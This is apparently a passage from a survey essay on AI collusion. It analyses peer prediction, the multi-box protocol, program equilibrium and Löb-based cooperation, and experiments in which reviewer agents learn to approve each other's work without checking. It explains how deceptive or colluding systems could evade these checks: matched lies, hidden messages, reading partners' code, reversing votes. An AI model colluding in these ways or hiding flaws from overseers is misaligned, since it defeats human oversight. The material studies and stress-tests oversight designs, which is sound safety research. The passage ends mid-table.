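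A system that reports a gap in a monitoring program can prove it by supplying the input that gets through. Proving that another system only pretends to share people's aims is much harder. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that a system may be unable to give convincing evidence even of its own misalignment, and suggested paying something for an admission and more for proof. But paying for an admission without proof also rewards aligned systems that falsely claim to be misaligned. Redwood Research proposes postponing the verdict until people have more powerful AI systems they trust and better tools for reading a model's motives, and holding most of the money in escrow until then. A patient system may accept the delay, but the people who asked about a safety plan would have to decide whether to adopt the plan before they knew if the report was true.

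## Agreement as a test of truth: peer prediction and the multi-box protocol

A bounty for exposing a conspiracy does little good when the judge can't tell a true report from an invented one. Peer prediction avoids this problem by rewarding each player for how well its answer predicts the other players' answers, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is true. Economists and computer scientists developed it for tasks like restaurant reviews and student grading, where nobody has a list of correct answers to check against. If it also worked for questions about AI agency, people could reward truthful answers without being able to recognize them.

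### Paying an answer for what it predicts

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their scheme relies on the fact that what one honest observer sees is evidence of what another will see. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 players, each of whom privately sees a "high" or "low" sign of something's quality. On average, two-thirds see "high". The probability that any other player saw the same sign is 0.8 for a player who sees "high" and 0.6 for a player who sees "low".

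The organizer knows these figures. When a player reports "high", the organizer treats the report as a forecast that every other player will say "high" with probability 0.8, and scores it against what the others say. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

| | Other player says "high" | Other player says "low" |
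|---|---|---|
| **Player says "high"** | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| **Player says "low"** | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If the other players are honest, a player that sees "high" earns 0.68 on average by saying so and 0.36 by saying "low", while a player that sees "low" earns 0.52 by saying so and 0.20 by saying "high". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which players earn about 0.63 on average. But it is also an equilibrium for everybody to always say "high", since nobody gains by being the only one to change, and the players prefer this equilibrium because each of them earns 0.92.

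Han and colleagues ask how large a group must be to gain from collusion if its members agree on a plan in advance and everyone else stays honest. With the figures in their example, a group that always says "high" gains on average once it has 28 members. It needs 45 if its members want to avoid losing whichever sign they see. These thresholds depend on the number of players. In a panel of ten, which seems more realistic for superintelligent systems, four colluders are enough to gain on average.

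*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes punishing unanimous answers to make honesty more attractive. But honest players sometimes agree unanimously too, and in a small panel they will do so fairly often.

### Comparing answers across questions

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that the original scheme works only if the organizer knows beforehand how the players' observations are correlated. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) removed this requirement for yes/no questions by giving each player several similar questions. A player earns 1 point if it gives the same answer as another player to a question they share. It loses 1 point if its answer to a second question matches the other player's answer to a third. The penalty cancels out agreement that would occur by chance.

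Suppose two players each answer 80% of the questions correctly, their errors are independent, and half the true answers are "yes". On a shared question, they agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), which is 68% of the time. On different questions, they agree half the time. An honest pair therefore earns an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question.

| What both players do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average score |
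|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer truthfully** | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| **Always say "yes"** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Say "yes" if the question has an even number of letters** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty removes any benefit from always saying "yes". A player with an honest partner can't do better by being dishonest, because counting letters earns 0 and reversing every answer earns −0.18. But if both players count letters, they earn almost three times as much as an honest pair. In general, two honest players who are each right with probability *a* earn 2(*a* − 0.5)², so they match the letter counters only if they never make a mistake.

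Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honesty pays best in their scheme, but they assumed that the true answer is the only thing a player can observe about a question. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) drops this assumption. Students grading an essay, for example, can see its length and grammatical errors at a glance and base their grades on these instead of reading it.

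No scoring formula can solve this problem if it must work without advance knowledge of how the players' observations are distributed. The proof compares two kinds of observation that the formula can elicit, where reporting the first earns at least as high a score as reporting the second. The first kind could be irrelevant, such as essay length, while the second is what people want to know. The formula receives only the reports, so it can't distinguish this case from the reverse. If careful reading also takes some effort, every player strictly prefers to report the irrelevant feature.

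According to Gao and colleagues, human participants reported truthfully in several studies but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

### Spot checks and the value of expertise

Gao and colleagues propose comparing some answers with those of a trusted evaluator. In the yes/no example, suppose people check a share of the answers against the truth, and again subtract chance agreement from the score. Honest players earn 0.30 on a checked question and letter counters earn nothing. If peer prediction sets the pay for the remaining questions, honesty pays better only when people check more than about 52% of the answers. If unchecked answers earn a flat amount instead, honesty pays better at any rate of checking, as long as it takes no extra effort. Gao and colleagues proved that the flat payment never requires more checking than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined, so someone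 who can check some answers may be better off without peer prediction.

However, spot checks help only with questions that people can answer themselves, so they don't help with forecasts of what an agent will do in ten years. If a system can tell which questions people can check, it can answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

Others have tried to repair the scoring itself. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) points out that players have no reason to use an irrelevant feature if the true answers would earn them more. The true answers earn more only if honest players agree strongly on them and they vary enough from question to question. It is hard for them to earn more than answers based on a feature that every player reads without error, and with yes/no questions a superintelligent system could easily find such a feature that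 splits the questions evenly.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) starts from the observation that experts usually know what less careful people will say. Asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. Someone who knows that the correct answer is Maine also knows that most others will say Florida. Under ordinary peer prediction, this person has a reason to say Florida too. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism therefore lets players report the superficial answer alongside their own and pays more for information that requires more expertise. In the grading example, a student can submit one grade for grammar and another for quality.

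This could work against laziness, which was the original worry. It seems less useful against systems that share an aim, because the organizer might mistake a lie that only superintelligent systems would think of for the highest level of expertise.

Another difficulty is that players know more than they can report. A system that examines a safety plan may be 70% confident that the plan works but have to answer yes or no. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studies players who turn a fine-grained observation into a yes/no report by choosing a cutoff. Several well-known schemes lose most of the equilibria they have when players observe only "yes" or "no". Monroe proposes a scheme with more stable cutoffs, which gives the organizer more choice about where players set them.

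### What a conspiracy does to the payments

All these schemes assume that players care only about their pay. They therefore rule out cases like one given by Shnayder and colleagues, in which a reviewer misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. In Drexler's setting, this means assuming that the AI systems have no stake in their answers beyond their pay.

The yes/no example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a player has found a flaw in a safety plan and expects its partner to answer honestly. Reporting the flaw earns 0.18 on average and hiding it loses 0.18, so an outside stake worth more than 0.36 makes hiding it worthwhile. If the player instead expects its partner to call the plan safe, calling it safe earns 0.50 and reporting the flaw loses 0.50, so the player gains by lying even without an outside stake.

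Peer prediction is worse than debate or a bounty when one honest player is surrounded by liars. The honest player looks like someone who got the answer wrong, and loses money. In a debate or a bounty, that player can win by exposing everyone else, as long as the judge can follow the evidence.

### Training language models on mutual prediction

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. In each round, a small model, the "expert", estimates how likely another model was to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads an answer to the same question from a third model, the "source", and estimates again. The source's score is the natural logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one. If its answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, it scores about 1.1, and if its answer lowers the probability from 20% to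 10%, it scores about −0.7. The models take turns in these roles.

The expert never has to decide which answer is correct. The hope is that honest, informative answers help it predict others' answers, including the wrong ones, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes other people will make.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. Then they used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. These answers came from four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, one of which had been told to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. This second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model.

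A second set of experiments measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. When a model acted as an ordinary judge, its verdicts were worse than random guesses if the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain this with the analogy of a juror who hears an informant. A juror who can't solve the case alone has to rely on the testimony more than one who can, so whether the testimony is true makes a bigger difference to that juror's predictions.

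This result is encouraging for questioning systems more capable than people, but the largest deceptive models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the gap was between small models and very small ones. The scores were also noisy. Depending on which models took part, the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of the questions, so the scores were reliable only when averaged over many questions. The correlation between score and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Questions about an agent's motives may have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

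Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility proof, because the theorem covers only models that have one private answer and can lie only by changing it into another. The letter-counting strategy uses information from outside that answer. The theorem also assumes that all the models and experts have the same expectations about one another's answers. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough pool of models and experts drawn from the same varied population.

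The paper acknowledges that neither theorem covers collusion. In a small test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores penalized deceptive models when they were a minority and rewarded them when they made up half the group or more. A much smaller expert did better, with scores that still mostly favored honesty. Each deceptive model had only been instructed to mislead. Models that had settled on the same false answer would presumably be easier to predict from one another and so score higher.

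### The multi-box protocol

Peer prediction pays players for agreeing and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, goes much further and lets agreement among superintelligent systems decide which of them people can safely release. The protocol works as follows:

1. People put several very different superintelligent systems in separate "boxes". The systems can't send messages to people or to each other. They can only submit documents to a shared record.
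2. A system may ask for changes to its own software or hardware, which are supposed to bring it closer to alignment in the ordinary sense of the word. The other systems vote on whether a change would make it more able or willing to escape.
3. A system that considers itself aligned submits a proof in ordinary language. Monitoring equipment attaches a description of the system's current hardware and software. The other systems either accept the proof or point out a flaw.
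4. No system can see how the others voted. A program compares the voting records and finds the largest group in which every pair agrees often enough. The majority view within this "consistent group" counts as the truth, and systems gain or lose reputation according to whether they voted with it.
5. A system leaves its box if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof. After the first release, a released system also audits the records before anyone else gets out.

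People don't check the proofs, because the proofs might be too difficult for them and the systems might trick them. But Drexler wants people to choose among plans after hearing the critics. Still, a proof that a particular superintelligent system is safe would be the sort of answer he was asking about.

Negozio compares the protocol to a story about students who miss an exam and blame a flat tire. The professor separates them and asks each one which tire it was. Their answers will match if the story is true, but probably won't if they invented it. Similarly, isolated systems with different designs could supposedly keep agreeing only by giving true answers, because there are countless false answers and the systems can't coordinate on one.

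An appendix states this as a theorem. Suppose each honest system votes wrongly 10% of the time, so that two honest systems agree on 82% of votes (0.9² + 0.1²). Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. With ten systems and a cutoff of 66% agreement, the formula in the proof gives at least a 98% chance that 200 votes will identify exactly the honest systems.

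The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption of 50% agreement, and it's easy to think of dishonest systems that violate it. A system that votes honestly 99 times out of 100 and lies once agrees with an honest system about 81% of the time, so it joins the consistent group and still has a good reputation when it lies on the vote that matters to it. Systems can also lie by reversing every vote. Six systems that do this agree with each other 82% of the time, just as honest ones do, because a yes/no question has only one false answer, unlike a question about a flat tire. They would outvote four honest systems because the program picks the largest group.

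The rule against hidden messages has a similar weakness. A system that reports a hidden message in another's submission earns an extremely large reputation reward, and the sender faces immediate termination. The paper argues that a message nobody detects can't help a conspiracy, because nobody receives it. But the intended recipient might detect the message and not report it. Reputation is valuable mainly because it leads to release, and a successful conspiracy could lead to release too.

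The protocol also deliberately gives every system the same outside stake, since the paper assumes they all want to get out. One suggested safeguard is to run several separate groups in parallel and have the candidates from each group examine the others' records before any candidate is released. A single honest candidate could then block a dangerous one. This is a better use of diversity than majority voting, although a dishonest candidate could presumably block an honest one in the same way.

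### When suspects can guess the same alibi

Even if the protocol asked for detailed answers instead of votes, liars might be able to match their stories without communicating. Two criminals who know each other well can often guess which alibi the other will choose. If they have agreed only to say they were at a café, each may be able to guess what the other will claim they ate. A truthful third suspect who doesn't know them gives a different account and looks like the liar.

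A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Negozio claims that the truth is the only Schelling point for isolated superintelligent systems. But a lie can also stand out, perhaps because it's the simplest one or the one that most benefits every system that might tell it. Three isolated systems that choose at random among many equally suitable lies will rarely all choose the same one, but if each has a 90% chance of choosing the most obvious lie, all three will choose it about 73% of the time.

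Isolation doesn't prevent this kind of matching. In the map-coloring game, isolated provers fail because the judge's unpredictable questions require them to coordinate using information they don't have. But systems that evaluate the same safety plan all see the same question, so they have the information they need to predict each other's answers.

Several features of the protocol make it easier for the systems to guess one another's choices. Each system can learn how its rivals work from the descriptions attached to the proofs, and systems that know one another's programs could also make their cooperation conditional on what those programs do. Negozio addresses part of this danger by denying the systems large, freely usable memories, so that they can't simulate one another. But predicting a choice usually doesn't require a full simulation. The paper also relies on a conjecture that the opinions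 of intelligent agents converge on the truth as their intelligence increases. If so, their opinions about which lie would work best should also converge.

The argument about alibis has limits too. A long story is harder to match than a short one. If two systems match each independent detail with probability 0.9, they match all of twenty details only about 12% of the time. The systems also have to want compatible lies. Two systems with different goals might agree that a safety plan should contain a gap but disagree about where. These limits suggest asking isolated systems for detailed reasons and comparing them, which people could do at least roughly without understanding every step. But a careful liar would tell the truth about almost everything and leave out a single flaw, so the details would match because they are true.

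No one knows how well differently built superintelligent systems could guess each other's lies. But the claim that they could agree for long only on the truth looks too strong. It treats each lie as a random choice, and a system that wants others to believe it has good reasons not to choose its lies at random.

### How alike current models are

Current language models provide some evidence on how often separate systems make the same choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had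 highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, so raw agreement mostly measures accuracy. Goel and colleagues therefore measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy predicts. They found that this overlap was greater among more capable models, and that models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves.

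Shared errors make agreement weaker evidence. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and random, an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. If instead both are wrong on 10% of the questions, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an agreed answer is wrong about 8% of the time. Peer prediction also rewards shared errors. In the yes/no example, an honest pair scores 0.18 when its errors are independent and 0.30 when both players are wrong on 10% of the questions. Training models on these scores could therefore make their errors more alike.

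These studies measured mistakes rather than lies, but models also resemble each other when a question has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. The models had no reason to coordinate, so their similarity gives some support to the argument about alibis, although models trained on much the same text may be more alike than the deliberately different systems Negozio assumes.

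People could select a more varied panel by testing candidates on questions with known answers and rejecting pairs whose mistakes overlap too much. This would make honest agreement more informative, but it wouldn't show whether the systems would choose the same lie. Two systems that get different physics problems wrong may still see the same opportunity to exploit a flawed safety plan.

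## Collusion without messages: systems that can predict each other

Even if two isolated systems can guess the same alibi, each must still decide whether to stay silent about a flaw when it could gain by reporting it. With the earlier payoffs and no outside stake, each system does better by reporting, no matter what its partner does, so two systems that know nothing about each other should both report. That may change if each knows enough about how the other makes decisions, because a system can then make its silence depend on its partner's without exchanging a message.

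### Yudkowsky's designer and checker

Yudkowsky's objection to schemes like Drexler's rests on this possibility. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. People ask another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the design. The two goals conflict, as Drexler recommends. But the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, without knowing what that checker wants. The checker only has to verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code.

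The commitment must still bind the designer after the checker has approved the design and has nothing left to offer. A simpler version of the example avoids this difficulty. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and that superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker can see this, but people can't.

Yudkowsky thinks people can't take part in such deals because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He therefore expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) relates this worry to the hope that a variety of AI systems could provide checks and balances like those in the American constitution. The systems might respect these checks among themselves and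 still treat people as an unchecked government would.

The example shows that opposed goals don't prevent collusion if the players can divide the prize. The larger the group, though, the less each member gets. Suppose control of the future is worth 1,000 to a system that has all of it, and a share is worth proportionally less. Two conspirators then get 500 each, while fifty get 20 each, so a bounty of 25 would tempt any of the fifty. But nobody knows whether the prize is worth 1,000 or a billion to such a system.

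### Drexler's answer, and a view in between

When the two men discussed this in 2022, Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. He also rejected the assumption that a superintelligent system must be a mind with goals of its own. A language model learns to predict text and can simulate agents, but training for prediction doesn't reward it for pursuing those agents' goals. A system without a stake in a flawed plan would have no reason to accept the staple maximizer's offer.

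This answer is persuasive for pure predictors but less so for current language models, because developers also train them with rewards for completing tasks, some of which are long.

Yudkowsky conceded that people might get fairly weak systems not to cooperate with one another, but doubted that such systems could protect the world from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler proposed using them for bounded work in engineering, strategic planning and simulated attack and defense, so that people could build strong physical defenses first. Yudkowsky preferred a single system that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. His proposal resembles Drexler's 2015 idea of keeping specialists ignorant. Systems that police one another have to think about other minds and about deception. This is a real drawback of the games, because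 the knowledge that makes a system a good checker also helps it predict its partner.

A commenter on a related design, the open agency architecture, took a position between the two. The commenter expected the probability of collusion in an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate, to approach 1 as the players became increasingly superintelligent, but found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups. The commenter also recommended having AI systems supply only hints to algorithms that give correct answers whether or not the hints are good. For example, if the algorithm searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints, colluding systems can slow the search but can't make the algorithm accept a false solution. Like the interactive proofs, this approach works only for questions that people can state exactly.

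### Programs that read each other's code

Drexler asked for something like a theorem, and game theory has several relevant ones. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which two people each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program can read the other's code before it acts. If neither person can gain by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. "Cooperating" in this game corresponds to staying silent about the flaw, and "defecting" to reporting it.

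The simplest colluding program stays silent if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise reports. If both players submit this program, each earns 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program reports, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Silence is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, without messages or any threat of later retaliation.

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) summarizes it, program equilibria can produce any payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the game about the flawed plan, that minimum is 1. So when programs can read each other, mutual silence becomes a possible equilibrium, but mutual reporting remains one too.

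*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against each other if somebody adds an irrelevant comment to the code of one. If matching code were the only way to collude, using systems from different developers would be a sufficient precaution.

But Caspar Oesterheld devised a more tolerant program in 2019. It stays silent with 1% probability, and otherwise it simulates its partner and does whatever the simulated partner does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation usually starts another, but the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The innermost program stays silent, and all the others copy it. A player that switched to always reporting would earn 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, instead of 3.

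Oesterheld also proved that games played by programs of this type correspond to repeated games. This weakens Drexler's precaution of restarting the systems after every question, because a system that simulates its partner can respond to a betrayal before it happens.

### Why two suspicious programs can trust each other

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what its partner will do. This approach goes back to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. The program in its main example stays silent if it finds a proof that its partner will stay silent, and otherwise reports. If the proof system proves only true statements, this program never stays silent while its partner reports.

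When two of these suspicious programs meet, both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on forever. Critch and his co-authors presented the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and that both programs would defect.

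The explanation is a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Let *C* be the statement that both programs stay silent. A proof of *C* would make both programs stay silent, and this fact follows directly from the programs' definition, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows in a short derivation. The proof system can therefore prove "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true." By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove *C* itself. Leaving out the limit on length, the argument runs as follows:

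1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *C* is true."
2. Suppose *S* is provable. The proof system can check the proof, so it can also prove that *S* is provable. Together with *S*, this gives a proof of *C*.
3. A proof of *C* makes both programs stay silent. So if *S* is provable, then *C* is true.
4. Step 3 has just established *S*. Since *S* is now proved, *C* is true.

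The search can also be quick. Critch and colleagues note that the programs finish in a fraction of a second if they try the right proof first, and a superintelligent system that knows the theorem would presumably know which proof to try.

The same theorem has the opposite effect on a seemingly more trusting program, which stays silent unless it finds a proof that its partner will report. Finding such a proof makes the program report, so two of these programs report each other. Suspicious systems may therefore be worse than trusting ones for the people asking the questions.

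Even specialists find these results hard to predict. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that one program in the 2022 paper always defects, although Critch and his co-authors had expected it to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. The program is only a few lines long, so their mistake supports Yudkowsky's claim that people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. But AI agents wrote most of the new paper's 159,000 lines of formal proof, and a proof-checking program verified every step. People can therefore get trustworthy answers about simple colluding programs from AI systems they don't trust, as long as the question is exact.

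### How well the players have to know each other

AI systems would rarely know each other's code completely, but partial knowledge may be enough. Suppose each player can tell with accuracy *q* whether its partner follows the same rule as itself, and the players' errors are independent. The rule is to stay silent if the partner seems to be of the same kind, and otherwise to report. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each member of a matching pair earns an average of

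3*q*² + 5*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² = 1 + 3*q* − *q*².

A player that switches to always reporting finds its partner silent only when the partner mistakes it for its own kind. It therefore earns

5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*.

A system gains nothing by switching if *q*² − 7*q* + 4 ≤ 0, which requires *q* to be at least (7 − √33)/2, or about 0.63. Two systems can therefore sustain silence even if each misjudges the other up to about 37% of the time. If they also share an outside stake worth 1 to each, the threshold falls to 0.57.

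People could respond by raising the reward for a lone report, but the reward needed grows very quickly as recognition improves. The middle column of the table below shows how large it must be before a system gains by switching.

The right-hand column shows the share of players that must already be conspirators for collusion to spread, calculated with the original reward of 5. It assumes that players meet at random and that the more successful kinds become more common. When nearly everyone reports, a conspirator does slightly worse than the rest because it sometimes mistakes a reporter for another conspirator and gets 0 instead of 1.

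| Accuracy of recognition | Reward needed to make switching pay | Share of conspirators needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 9.6 | 42% |
| **90%** | 154 | 6% |
| **99%** | about 19,500 | 0.5% |

At 70% accuracy, a few conspirators would probably die out before they could spread. At 99%, one in 200 players would be enough.

### Experiments with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues study partial knowledge more generally. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its partner might be, instead of the partner's code. How informative these probabilities are depends on the game's transparency, which a designer can control. The game is the same as Tennenholtz's when transparency is full and becomes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma when there is none.

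The programs in this model cooperate if they are confident enough that their partner is one they would cooperate with. Yudkowsky had suggested to Drexler a similar strategy, in which a superintelligence simulates a range of possible partners and cooperates if the expected level of cooperation is high enough.

One theorem gives conditions under which knowledge about a partner makes no difference. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but acts differently in the game, and neither player chooses its program at random. Then the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in a prisoner's dilemma both players report. This could happen if the players learn about each other only from a set of tests, because a program can pass every test and still behave differently afterward. The paper notes that people who test AI systems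 have the same problem if a system can tell a test from real use.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote eight programs, including the suspicious and trusting proof-seekers. They calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. With full transparency, some equilibria had full cooperation and others had none, but every simulated population reached full cooperation. The suspicious proof-seeker had a role in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

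The researchers then varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about a partner's identity that the information removes, in steps of 1%. Cooperation appeared suddenly. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium had mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed 14% transparency to cooperate if the information reflected how their partners behaved, and 7% if it reflected how similar their code was. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

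For the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem and experiments strengthen the case for Drexler's advice to limit what players know. But the sharp thresholds come from eight small programs and may not hold for others. They also depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold above which it always occurs.

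### From toy programs to AI systems

In the theory of program equilibrium, the players are people who submit programs and want them to earn as much as possible. In Drexler's setting, people want the programs to report flaws, so they would never knowingly submit one that stays silent with its partner. The theorems are therefore a concern only if AI systems acquire a rule of staying silent that their developers don't want. A system might learn the rule in training, or adopt it after reasoning about its situation. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover how an agent itself should learn or reason.

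There is little evidence about how learning systems would behave. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) mentions only one earlier publication on machine learning in games of this kind, by Adrian Hutter in 2020. His learners reached mutual cooperation, but they used special methods that account for how a player influences its opponent's learning.

The training method may also affect how a system treats its copies. According to evidential decision theory, a system should cooperate with a near-copy because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because the choice doesn't affect what the copy does. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite one common learning method that behaves more like the causal theory and several others that can lead to evidential behavior. Developers who want copies to report each other might therefore prefer methods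 that lead to causal behavior, though nobody knows whether that behavior would persist in a superintelligent system.

Large groups make this kind of collusion harder. Suppose each of Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences stays silent only if it recognizes the other nineteen as fellow conspirators. All twenty then stay silent only if 380 separate judgments are correct. If each judgment is independently right 99% of the time, all 380 are right in about 2% of cases, rising to 68% if each is right 99.9% of the time. Two players need only two correct judgments, which fits the commenter's view that pairs are much more dangerous than large groups. But the large group would be more likely to succeed if errors had a common cause than if they were independent.

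Simulation also takes more computation in larger groups. With three players, a program like Oesterheld's simulates two partners, and each simulation usually starts two more. The tenth level of nesting contains more than 900 simulations on average. The simplest method therefore no longer works, though superintelligent systems might find a shortcut.

Current AI systems are also much harder to analyze than the programs in the theorems. A neural network is a huge collection of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about what it will do. The suspicious proof-seeker doesn't cooperate with a partner it can't analyze, even if that partner would have cooperated. The proof doesn't have to guarantee cooperation, though. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its partner will cooperate with at least 90% probability. If it finds one, it cooperates with 90% probability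 itself. When two of these programs play each other, they both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

AI systems may not stay opaque either. Researchers are developing tools to read what goes on inside neural networks, partly to detect dishonesty. Duclaux and colleagues expect these tools to also help AI systems reason about each other. People might therefore want to use the tools on each player but keep the results from the others.

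People can decide how much the players learn about each other. They could hide from a critic which model wrote the plan it is reviewing, and use different models on the two sides of a debate. The multi-box protocol does nearly the opposite by showing each system how its rivals work. People could also secretly replace some players with versions trained to report every flaw but otherwise as similar as possible to the originals. If the remaining players can't tell which players were replaced, they can't make their silence depend on whether they are playing with an original or a replacement.

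Keeping the systems ignorant of each other protects the questioners only if each system would rather report when it knows nothing about its partner. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which neither player randomizes remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, including none. In the game about the flawed plan, mutual silence is such an equilibrium when the outside stake is greater than 2. Ignorance can make the systems less confident of reaching this equilibrium, but can't remove it. A superintelligent system may also infer a good deal about its partner from the little it is allowed to see, and the models don't include an estimate of how much.

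## Collusion observed among current AI agents

The theory of program equilibrium shows when collusion is possible, but not whether real AI systems will collude. In 2026, researchers observed language models colluding in games built to study collusion, and agents at OpenAI colluded on a large scale although no one had planned it. None of these systems was superintelligent, and most had much less to gain from colluding than Drexler's players might have.

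### Two reviewers who stop checking

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang built the game that Cahyono later adapted to study penalties. Two agents play ten episodes. In each episode, they do separate tasks, such as analyzing a piece of code, and then each decides whether to accept the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of what its partner did, and must otherwise reject. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PROVE* that no agent ever receives a complete log, because a log usually runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters and each agent can send only about 1,000 per episode.

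After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth. Each then writes itself a private note, which it remembers in later episodes.

Collusion never appeared in the first episode, but it appeared later in 93.6% of runs across ten models. In one typical run, an agent twice follows the rule and rejects its partner's work because a log is missing, and each time it learns that the work was correct and its verdict wrong. By the fourth episode, it has concluded in its notes that a missing log doesn't always require rejection. It accepts the work and learns that this verdict was right. Its partner has drawn the same lesson, and from then on the two approve each other's work without checking it.

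The private notes predict this change well. Among agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 that were still rejecting, 97.2% of those that had relaxed the rule in their latest note accepted in the next episode, compared with none of those that hadn't. For Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, the figures were 63.8% and 11.4%. The notes may partly record a decision the agent has already made rather than cause it, but they would still give a human reader some warning.

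### How accurate feedback rewards breaking the rule

Nobody gives the agents false feedback in this game, but the scoring still rewards blind acceptance. The partner's work is correct in about 87% of episodes, so an agent that accepts it blindly earns an average of 8.7 of the 10 points available for its verdict, while one that follows the rule earns 1.3. Each agent also receives 10 points when its partner's verdict is right, so the two always earn the same total.

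| Average points for each agent | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
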